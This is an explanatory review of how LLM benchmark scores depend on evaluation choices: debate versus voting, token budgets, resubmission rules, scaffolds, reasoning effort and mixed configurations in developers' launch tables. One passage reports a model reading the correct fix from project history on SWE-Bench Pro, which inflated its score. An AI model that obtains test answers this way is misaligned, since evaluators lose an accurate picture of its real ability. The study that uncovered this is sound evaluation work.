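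Suppose the majority vote is right on 70 percent of questions, only a minority of agents is right on 12 percent, and no agent is right on 18 percent. If debate recovers half of the minority answers, solves 5 percent of the questions no agent had solved, and changes 4 percent of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises by 6 + 0.9 − 2.8 = 4.1 points. If it changes 10 percent of the right answers instead, accuracy falls by 0.1 points. When the vote is more accurate, debate can correct fewer answers and has more right ones to lose.

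Zhao and colleagues found that debate helped Qwen2.5-3B little but gave the newer Qwen3-4B a persistent gain. They compared a vote over 20 Qwen3-4B samples with a five-round debate among four agents, scored at round 3. Averaged over AMC, MATH-500, GPQA and five MMLU subjects, debate scored 74.8 percent and voting 71.6. On one MMLU subject, moral reasoning, debate scored 50 percent and voting 30, a difference of 12 questions out of 60. Without that subject, the averages are 78.3 for debate and 77.5 for voting, so most of the published advantage comes from those 12 questions, though debate may well help Qwen3-4B.

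### Debate compared with a better prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and ran each experiment three times. Each method was significantly better than a single chain of thought in at most 20 percent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. But debate with GPT-4o-mini scored higher than a single direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with the earlier studies that reported gains.

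The results therefore depend heavily on both the baseline and the prompt used in the debate. The simplest debate method, which follows Du and colleagues, did not include an instruction to reason step by step, although the chain-of-thought baseline did. When Zhang and colleagues added this instruction to the debate prompt, debate beat a single chain of thought on eight of the nine benchmarks. The table averages their GPT-4o-mini results over the seven benchmarks where voting is possible.

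| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single direct answer | 74.0 |
| Debate without the step-by-step instruction | 77.7 |
| Single chain of thought | 79.0 |
| Vote over chains of thought | 80.4 |
| Debate with the step-by-step instruction | 80.5 |

With the same instruction, debate and voting were equally accurate on average. Voting was more accurate on five of the seven benchmarks, but debate's leads on MMLU and MATH were large enough to even out the averages. The main finding, that debate usually fails to beat a single chain of thought, therefore depends partly on the prompts. There is stronger support for the conclusion that debate has no general advantage over voting.

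Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain the result. Increasing the number of rounds from two to four, or the number of agents from three to nine, rarely changed which method ranked first. Zhang and colleagues also found that voting gained more accuracy from extra tokens than debate did. Some debate methods corrected many wrong answers but also changed many right ones to wrong, and the more cautious methods did less of both.

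### A lead for mixture-of-agents

The best evidence for multi-agent setups comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who gave 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Llama 3.1 70B. They tried 34 configurations with up to about 20 times the compute of a single chain of thought. The table shows the most accurate configuration of each method.

| Method | Best configuration | Model responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
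| Single chain of thought | One response | 1 | 64.3 |
| Voting | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4 |

Self-refinement scored lower than a single chain of thought at every setting, despite using more compute. Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap.

With 1,000 questions, each score has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 points either way. Mixture-of-agents beats a single chain of thought by 7.1 points, which is far too large a difference to be chance. It beats voting by 2.7 points, and debate beats voting by 1.3. If the methods had answered separate sets of questions, differences at least that large would arise by chance 19 percent and 53 percent of the time, respectively.

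The two methods answered the same questions, however, so a paired test is more sensitive. A 1.3-point lead means that debate answered 13 more questions correctly. By McNemar's test, that lead is significant only if the methods differed, with one right and the other wrong, on fewer than 44 questions. Two randomly sampled procedures would probably differ on more than that, so the lead is weak evidence that debate is more accurate. Mixture-of-agents leads by 27 questions, which is significant if the methods differed on fewer than 190. If they differed on about 120, the p-value would be about 0.014. Wunderlich and colleagues could settle this by counting the differing questions in their data.

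Mixture-of-agents may also have benefited from selection, because Wunderlich and colleagues tried about fifteen versions of it, about a dozen of debate and only a handful of voting. If all versions of a method were equally accurate and each score had an independent error of 1 point, the best of fifteen would score 1.7 points too high on average and the best of four 1.0 points too high. This difference would account for 0.7 of the 2.7 points.

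Different configurations of mixture-of-agents were consistently more accurate than voting with similar compute. One with three proposers and two layers, which takes only four calls, scored 70.1 percent, higher than the best voting result. For a given amount of compute, accuracy was highest with one more proposer than layers. In debate, adding agents raised accuracy up to four agents, while adding rounds either had no effect or lowered it.

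The largest gains were on hard questions, which a single chain of thought got right less than 25 percent of the time. Averaged over methods, accuracy on these rose from 8.4 to 17.4 percent at the highest budgets. Voting alone tends to lower accuracy on such questions unless the wrong answers are widely scattered, so models that read other responses may have kept some right answers that a vote would discard. Some of the rise could also be regression to the mean. If the same responses were used to classify the questions and to calculate the baseline, questions with unlucky responses would look harder than they are.

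### Strong and weak participants

An aggregator that could reliably identify good reasoning would not need good proposals from every participant. Wunderlich and colleagues tested this in a setup with five proposers and four layers, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama for some roles.

| | 8B proposers | 70B proposers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B aggregator | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| 70B aggregator | 52.9 | 71.4 |

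The 70B model scored 64.3 percent when it answered alone and 52.9 percent, about 11 points less, when it combined weak proposals from the smaller model. The 8B aggregator scored 69.6 percent when it had strong proposals to copy. In this experiment, the quality of the aggregator's answers depended mostly on the quality of the proposals it read. Three large and two small proposers scored 67.5 percent, less than the 70.1 percent from three large proposers in two layers.

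Mixing models of similar strength is more promising, because they may make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues drew each response in a debate at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With the simplest method, mixed debate averaged 76.7 percent accuracy across the nine benchmarks, while debates using only one of the models averaged 74.3 and 69.9 percent. They also report that mixed debate beat the 72.5 percent average of the two models' single chains of thought. However, it scored slightly below the better model, GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 77.0 percent alone.

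Mixing models did better once the agents also had the step-by-step instruction. On the seven benchmarks where voting is possible, mixed debate averaged 82.1 percent, 1.7 points more than a vote over GPT-4o-mini's answers. Zhang and colleagues did not include a vote over answers from both models, which would be needed to show that the exchange itself helped.

Giving copies of one model different personas is an easier way to add variety. Choi and colleagues assigned Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor, lawyer and programmer. On professional medicine questions, two rounds of debate scored 84.2 percent and a majority vote scored 82.4, a difference of five questions. On GSM8K, the vote scored 93.7 percent and debate scored 80.3. A persona gives the model no new knowledge, so large gains from this method would be surprising.

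### Vote or consensus

Debates also differ in how they end. Some end with a vote, which lets agents keep different answers, while others use a consensus rule and continue until enough agents accept one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules and three consensus rules, using three Llama 3 8B agents with different personas and changing only the rule. The consensus rules required agreement by more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents.

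| Test | One chain of thought | Voting rules | Consensus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The voting averages leave out approval voting, in which agents can vote for any number of answers. The agents often voted for every answer, and 59 percent of those debates ended without a decision.

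Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning, where they report that voting scores 13.2 points higher on average. That average combines gains of 26.4 points on MuSR, 13.1 on SQuAD and 0.2 on StrategyQA, so it doesn't show how much voting would help on a typical reasoning test. The MuSR result also looks odd. If the questions were the usual two-suspect kind, guessing would score about 50 percent, and scores below 30 would suggest that many responses contained no usable answer. In that case, voting may have helped mainly by making agents choose from a list.

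Discussions also lasted longer under voting, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 under consensus, partly because agents could not vote until the third round. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds before voting. Some of the difference on knowledge questions could therefore come from the shorter discussions under consensus.

### Models that already reason at length

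Most of these experiments used models that don't reason at length before answering. A reasoning model already checks and revises its work within one response, so other agents may have less to add. Li and colleagues tested this with Pangu-7B, an open model with a reasoning mode that users can switch off. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a single response without reasoning.

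| Procedure, reasoning off | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | +6.1 | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| Debate ending in a vote | +0.4 | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| Adversarial debate with a judge | −13.3 | −4.4 | −5.5 |
| Single response with reasoning on | +4.2 | +3.2 | +11.6 |

With reasoning on, Li and colleagues tried one multi-agent procedure per test. Debate added 1.5 points on ARC-Challenge, while self-refinement lowered the HumanEval score by 4.3 points, or seven problems. Self-refinement had improved the quick first drafts written with reasoning off, but it did harm when the first draft was already good. These results come from one small model, and the gain with reasoning off conflicts with self-refinement's failure for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro. On ARC-Challenge, debate used far more tokens than self-refinement to reach a similar accuracy, and some debates used about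 70,000.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single models with multi-agent setups under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens spent on reasoning before an answer. It uses FRAMES and MuSiQue, two tests whose questions require several linked facts. In its version of debate, two agents answer the question and criticise each other's answers, and an aggregator decides the final answer. The table shows results averaged over both tests at the highest limit, 10,000 tokens, and includes a single model prompted to analyse the question for longer.

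| Models | Single | Single, longer analysis | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.2 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 50.1 | 51.1 | 51.8 |

Debate scored lower than a single model in all four combinations of open model and test, and higher in all four with Gemini, though most of the individual gaps were within the margin of error. The claim in the paper's title fits the open models better than Gemini, and other multi-agent setups better than debate. For example, a pipeline that split each question into ordered steps averaged 38.7 percent over all the models and tests, compared with 42.6 percent for a single model and 42.0 percent for debate.

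The way Tran and Kiela count compute may explain Gemini's results. They set a token limit, and a single Gemini call often stopped well below it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220 to 290 tokens alone and 480 to 570 in the step-by-step pipeline. Several calls therefore produced more reasoning than one under the same limit. Asking the single model for a longer analysis removed more than half of debate's lead.

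Counting only thinking tokens also leaves out the compute used to read other agents' messages. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time from arithmetic operations and memory transfers, while Zhang and colleagues matched the number of calls and then compared tokens. A method can use little compute by one of these measures and a lot by another, so "equal compute" means something different in each study.

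Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument for single models. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything a single model can see and $M$ is a set of messages computed from $C$, the data processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising a text cannot add information about the answer, so an ideal reader of $C$ does at least as well as an ideal reader of $M$.

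The inequality sets a limit for perfect reasoners, but it doesn't predict which setup will score higher in practice. A mathematics problem already contains all the information needed to solve it, and a real model fails because it doesn't carry out the right computation. Another agent's message can supply a useful step without adding information in this sense. In debate, each agent also sees the original question alongside the messages.

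Tran and Kiela accept that the argument weakens when a model uses its context badly, and they tested this by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. With 30 percent of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single model did better than the step-by-step pipeline. The gap narrowed at 50 percent, and at 70 percent the pipeline was clearly better. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not cause this reversal. Splitting the work may help a model handle misleading text, but few reasoning benchmarks are nearly that noisy.

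## Token budgets, retries and scaffolds

In Verma's test of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, increasing the cap on response length from 8 to 1,024 tokens raised the score from 0.08 to 93.18 percent. Evaluators rarely set a cap as low as 8, but models can now use millions of tokens on one problem, so evaluators have to decide when to stop them, how many answers to accept, and which tools and instructions to provide.

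### Responses that reach the cap

In Verma's test, raising the token cap from 128 to 512 increased accuracy from 4.85 to 92.04 percent, which was most of the total change. An evaluator can check whether the cap is lowering a score by counting the responses that reached it. With greedy decoding, a response that ends before the cap should be the same under a larger one, so raising the cap can change only the responses that reached it. At 512 tokens, 3.0 percent of responses reached the cap, so a larger cap could add at most 3 percentage points, and going to 1,024 tokens added 1.14. At 256 tokens, most responses reached the cap, so that score was nearly useless as a measure of the model's ability.

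The share of responses that reach the token cap is only an upper limit on the accuracy lost to it, because some responses give their answer and then keep going. With a cap of 256 tokens, 40.8 percent of responses finished but 51.55 percent were marked correct, so at least 10.75 percent of all responses were marked correct despite being cut off.

A shared cap can also distort a comparison. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B filled a 256-token cap with its chain of thought, so an evaluator who used that cap for both modes would conclude that reasoning severely harms the model's arithmetic. Verma recommends raising the cap on a separate set of questions until almost no responses reach it, and reporting the cap, the actual response lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap and the stopping rules.

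### Budgets of millions of tokens

On tasks that involve tools, a model works in a loop: it reasons, runs a command, reads the result and reasons again. At each step the model reads the earlier text again, so the total number of tokens processed grows much faster than the text. A run of 20 steps that each add 5,000 tokens produces 100,000 tokens of text, but the model reads 950,000 tokens of earlier text in total.

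*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how larger budgets change the scores of strong models. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the main experiment, they tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added existing data from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

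All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and stopping rules. The researchers changed three things from usual practice:

- They raised the limit to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, counting everything the model read and wrote.
- When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary, so that it could keep working.
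- A run could submit up to 999 answers. It ended early if another model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right, and a correct answer ended the run. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per question in each condition.

The table shows how much accuracy rose between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the budget in this experiment, averaged over models and both conditions. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro contains software repairs, and HealthBench contains medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

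| Benchmark | Questions | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
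| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains are averages over very different models. No gain can be negative under the scoring rule used here, so if the ± figures are standard deviations across models, at least one model gained about 20 points on each of the first two benchmarks. The FrontierMath figure is also fragile because it comes from only 12 questions, so an average gain of 11.7 points equals 1.4 questions. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

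McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets above the usual level would do little to improve scores on the two software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for TerminalBench, where the tested budget was only 1.4 times the usual one and the gain per tenfold increase in budget was close to FrontierMath's. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit, as were all ten models on a set of 71 hacking challenges with a limit of 50 million tokens.

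Most failed runs ended before using up their token budget. When models got no feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, 98 percent of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 2 percent because the budget ran out. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where budgets often ran out, in about a third of the runs without feedback. On the other benchmarks, a flat curve may therefore show where models stopped trying anything new, and a scaffold that pushed them towards different approaches might have achieved more with the same budget.

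### Credit for any correct submission

On the benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, the researchers counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct. This is reasonable when the model gets feedback, because the run stops at the first correct answer. But they also applied the rule to runs without feedback, where neither the model nor a user could know which submission to trust.

Suppose a model submits five independent answers to a question, each with a 20 percent chance of being right. There is a 67 percent chance that at least one is right, but only a 20 percent chance that the last one is, and a user would probably take the last one as the result. If any right submission counts as success, the no-feedback runs measure something close to pass@k, with the attempts made one after another. The resulting curves can't fall, even if the model submits the right answer and then replaces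 it with a wrong one.

McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs by first or last submission and found lower solve rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Solve rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct repair kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

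On Humanity's Last Exam, the first submission was right about 24 percent of the time, whether or not the model received feedback that an answer was wrong. Later submissions added 9.3 points without feedback, for a total of about 33 percent, and 25.2 points with it, for a total of about 50 percent. Feedback helps because it stops the model from settling on the rejected answer. But it is available on a benchmark of expert questions only because the evaluator has the answer key, so the 50 percent is an oracle result. A programmer with a good set of tests could get similar feedback in practice, but feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where later submissions added 12.7 points without it and 16.0 with it.

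The starting points in the table also differ from ordinary published scores because a run in this experiment could submit several answers before it reached the usual budget. Most evaluations that disclose the number of submissions allow only one. On HealthBench, models made 90 percent of their gain from resubmission within three submissions, which helps explain why resubmitting could help so much when a larger token budget added almost nothing.

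### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a question can spend them on one run or on ten runs of a million each. If $F(b)$ is the chance that a run with budget $b$ solves the question, and $B$ is the total, ten short runs are more likely to include a success when

$$1-\left(1-F(B/10)\right)^{10} > F(B)$$

Suppose one long run succeeds 60 percent of the time. Ten short runs do better if each has at least a 9 percent chance of success. But if no solution fits into a tenth of the budget, $F(B/10)$ is zero and any number of short runs will fail.

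McFadyen and colleagues compared using each benchmark's full budget on one run with splitting it across ten. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs began to beat one.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs, any correct | Ten runs ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 tokens |
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
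| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |

Short attempts did much better on the two benchmarks without tools, where a model can answer in a few thousand tokens and starting over uses few tokens. On the others, a run has to explore files or test calculations before it can succeed, and ten runs did better only when each had a large token budget. FrontierMath's gain of 2.8 points is equivalent to two of the 72 model-question pairs.

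The ten-run scores need the same caution as any pass@k result, because someone has to pick out the successful run. They also combine five runs that had correctness feedback with five that didn't, so they don't exactly measure performance under either condition. Grading errors are a smaller worry. On Humanity's Last Exam, a check against two stronger models found that the grading model had wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect submissions. At that rate, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one of 100 wrong submissions would be accepted, which is too low to explain a 19-point gain.

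On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models may gain less partly because they score higher on a single run and have less room to improve. The trend is also uncertain because it is based on only six models. Even on TerminalBench, where it was strongest, chance would produce a trend at least that strong about 6 percent of the time.

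### What larger budgets show about newer models

McFadyen and colleagues examined separately whether newer models solve questions that older ones couldn't, solve the same questions more reliably, or solve them with fewer tokens. They counted a question as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Newer models had more questions within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included the hacking challenges. They were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, and used fewer tokens on four of the six.

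A small fixed token budget can hide a newer model's ability to solve questions that earlier models could not, because those questions tend to be hard and take many tokens. On FrontierMath, the accuracy of the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving as they used more tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at a low limit would have seen a smaller difference between the generations.

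The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators report accuracy over a range of budgets instead of at one point, and that they state and justify the rules on submissions, feedback and the division of the budget. To track progress over time, evaluators should compare models at the same budgets, over a range wide enough for the newer models to use. Yet of 61 published sources on these benchmarks, 69 percent gave no token limit, 46 percent did not state how many submissions a run could make, and 56 percent omitted the number of runs per question.

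McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound, since more elaborate methods might raise the same models' scores. That is a fair description of the models' ability to reach a correct answer at some point. But the any-submission scores overestimate how often a user without an answer key would end up with a correct answer.

### The program around the model

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general assistants whose questions require browsing the web, reading files and combining several facts. Five models answered 139 of its questions, 53 easier and 86 harder, three times with each scaffold. In ReAct, the model simply alternates between reasoning and acting. In planner-actor-rater, the model writes a plan in one role, carries it out with tools in a second, and checks the result in a third, where it can send the result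 back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

The table gives accuracy on the harder questions. It leaves out 242 runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
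| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The highest-scoring model differs by scaffold. It is GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. Opus has the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points. Starace predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held for the Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. On the easier questions, the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

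The 28-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because the ReAct scaffold gave models a web browser, while the other two gave them a search tool and a text editor. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, Opus's accuracy differed by only 1 point, but planner-then-executor halved Haiku's, a loss of 26 points, and raised Gemini's by 11. How a scaffold organises the work can therefore change a score greatly even with the same tools.

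The failed runs also affect the comparison, because all of them involved Claude models with the two planning scaffolds. Counting them as wrong cuts Opus's gap from 28 points to 14 and puts GPT-5.5 first with planner-actor-rater as well. Leaving them out could overstate the Claude models' accuracy if the runs failed mainly on harder questions, so the true figures probably lie between the two sets of results.

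ReAct did worse than the planning scaffolds despite making more tool calls on the harder questions, where it averaged 22 per run, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 for the planning scaffolds. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to control costs. A model that reasons at length may do some of the planning and checking on its own, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller in normal use.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

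A longer chain of thought can lower the score when only the final answer counts. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to produce this effect. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to answer how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent of the time when it reasoned at length. It tended to return to the irrelevant numbers and try to use them.

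The researchers measured the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They asked for more or less reasoning, and they also sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method can mislead because a model may write more when its reasoning has gone wrong, in which case the error causes the length. Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer reasoning under both methods. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70 to 30 percent with five distractors appeared only under the second. On logic puzzles, the two methods gave opposite results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was more accurate at higher effort although its longer responses to a given puzzle were less accurate.

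Gema and colleagues found no such decline on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests. Irrelevant material in the prompt seems to be an important condition for the decline. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted responses by length in the same way and found that longer ones were less accurate on every benchmark and model when the prompt contained misleading text. Without that text, longer responses were more accurate on two of the four benchmarks. Because this comparison also uses responses whose length the models set themselves, it can't show that a smaller token budget would have improved accuracy.

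A model may also reach the right answer and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested this, mainly on small models that answer questions about images, by cutting chains of thought off after each step and forcing an answer. Stopping each chain at the first point where it gave the right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average.

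That figure assumes an oracle that chooses when to stop each chain. A chain with 20 steps gives the model 21 chances to answer correctly, and some of the correct answers will be lucky. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main cause, because models abandoned correct answers about twice as often on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier. But their results don't show that models should reason less in general. One of the models, R1-VL, scored 26.2 percent on the visual mathematics test MathVerse with no reasoning and 52.8 percent with its full chain of thought. Stopping all chains earlier saved tokens but didn't recover the correct answers that models had abandoned.

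Most users control reasoning through an effort setting, and real losses from raising it are hard to tell from chance. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 TerminalBench tasks at each level. The model solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, losing eight and gaining five. If the two levels were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 58 percent of the time. Repeated runs on another benchmark also showed about as many reversals as chance would produce.

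Sun and colleagues found that the standard SWE-Bench Pro environment includes each project's history, which can contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its accuracy at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. Some of the apparent gain from higher effort therefore probably came from searching more thoroughly for the answer rather than from better problem-solving.

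Higher effort still helps on some tests. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in large organisations, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, and the step from high to extra-high added 1.9 to 11.5 points. A few other models lost less than 2 points at some steps, which is within the margin of error. One possible cause is again a limit on length. Longer reasoning fills the context window sooner, and all 65 runs that filled it came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models.

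## Published comparisons that mix configurations

Most people see benchmark scores in a table that a developer publishes with a new model. The column headings name the models, and the configurations are in footnotes or missing. If two models were tested in different configurations, part of the gap between their scores comes from the configurations.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

Google introduced its first Gemini models in December 2023. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), compares the largest model, Gemini Ultra, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU. The first two rows below come from the report's main results table, and the other two come from an appendix.

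| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five worked examples | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 chains of thought, with routing | 90.04 | 87.29 |
| Greedy decoding | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| 32 chains of thought, without routing | 85.0 | about 87.3 |

With routing, the model writes 32 chains of thought, and the program returns the majority answer if enough of them reach it. Otherwise it returns a greedy answer written without a chain of thought. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions.

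Gemini Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 only with routing. With 32 sampled chains but no routing, GPT-4 was still ahead. Ultra's routed score was also the only one above 89.8 percent, the benchmark's estimate for human experts, so Google's claim that Ultra was the first model to reach expert level depended on routing.

The routing rule gained so much because Ultra's greedy and majority-vote answers failed on different questions. Where the chains agreed, the routed answer is the vote, so the 5-point gain over plain voting must all come from the other questions. If those made up a fifth of the test, greedy answers beat the vote on them by 25 points. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from routing. Google applied the same rule to both models, so comparing Ultra's 90.04 with GPT-4's 87.29 is fair for that setup. But the comparison is weak evidence of the accuracy a user gets from asking once and reading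 one answer.

Other rows in the report compare the models less evenly. On GSM8K, Ultra scored 94.4 percent with a vote over 32 samples. Google writes in the text that the previous best, 92 percent, used the same technique, but the table lists that GPT-4 score as a five-example chain of thought, with no mention of a vote. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, Google reported that Ultra led GPT-4V by more than 5 points, but Ultra scored 62.4 percent with a vote over 32 samples, while GPT-4V scored 56.8 percent with one answer per question. When both models gave one answer per question, Ultra led by 2.6 points.

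Among smaller models, Google reported that Gemini Pro scored 71.8 percent on MMLU with five examples, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 70 percent. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside test published soon afterward, put Gemini Pro slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that Gemini Pro chose option D far too often.

### Footnotes in recent launch documents

Developers now disclose more about their procedures, but they follow different rules. OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the general note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Most scores in Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's tests, are averages of five trials at maximum effort with default sampling, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic copied rivals' scores from the rivals' own documents and did not rerun the tests.

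These rules select different scores when maximum effort isn't the best setting. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum. OpenAI's rule would select the high-effort score, but taking the highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate performance.

How a developer combines repeated attempts into a score matters more than how many attempts it runs. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* reports averages over 15 attempts per problem on SWE-Bench Verified, except for the rival model Grok 4.2, which got 10. Using fewer attempts doesn't change the expected average, so it only makes Grok's score slightly noisier. On the visual test ZeroBench, however, Meta follows the benchmark's leaderboard and reports pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

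Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) likewise uses pass@8 on a test of condensed-matter physics. Google ran every model in the row this way, so readers can compare those scores with each other, but not with single-attempt scores from elsewhere.

Sometimes a single row of a results table mixes configurations. In a footnote, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) states that Deep Think's result on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad is pass@1, while the results taken from the website MathArena "are best of 32". The developer's own model therefore appears to have been scored under the stricter rule. But Deep Think works on several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, so one submitted answer may already involve a good deal of sampling and selection.

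Google DeepMind made that distinction more carefully in an earlier table, with separate rows for "single attempt" and "multiple attempts". The single-attempt rows exclude both majority voting and parallel computation, so Deep Think's pass@1 would not count as a single attempt.

Giving a model tools can close the gap between its score and another model's. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* compares the published AIME 2025 scores of two models from late 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 100 percent without tools, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 95 percent without tools and 100 percent with code execution. A reader who copies a Gemini score without its label could report either a 5-point lead for GPT-5.2 or a tie, depending on which score they copy.

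### Two tables, different scores

In autumn 2026 Google DeepMind published a table for its Gemini 4 models that includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two models from OpenAI's September table. Terminal-Bench-Science applies Terminal-Bench's command-line format to research work, and AutomationBench covers business workflows.

| Test | Astra, OpenAI's table | Fable 5.1, OpenAI's table | Astra, Google's table | Fable 5.1, Google's table |
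|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 59.1 | 52.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.6 | 52.6 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| AutomationBench | 41.4 | 31.4 | 41.4 | 31.4 |

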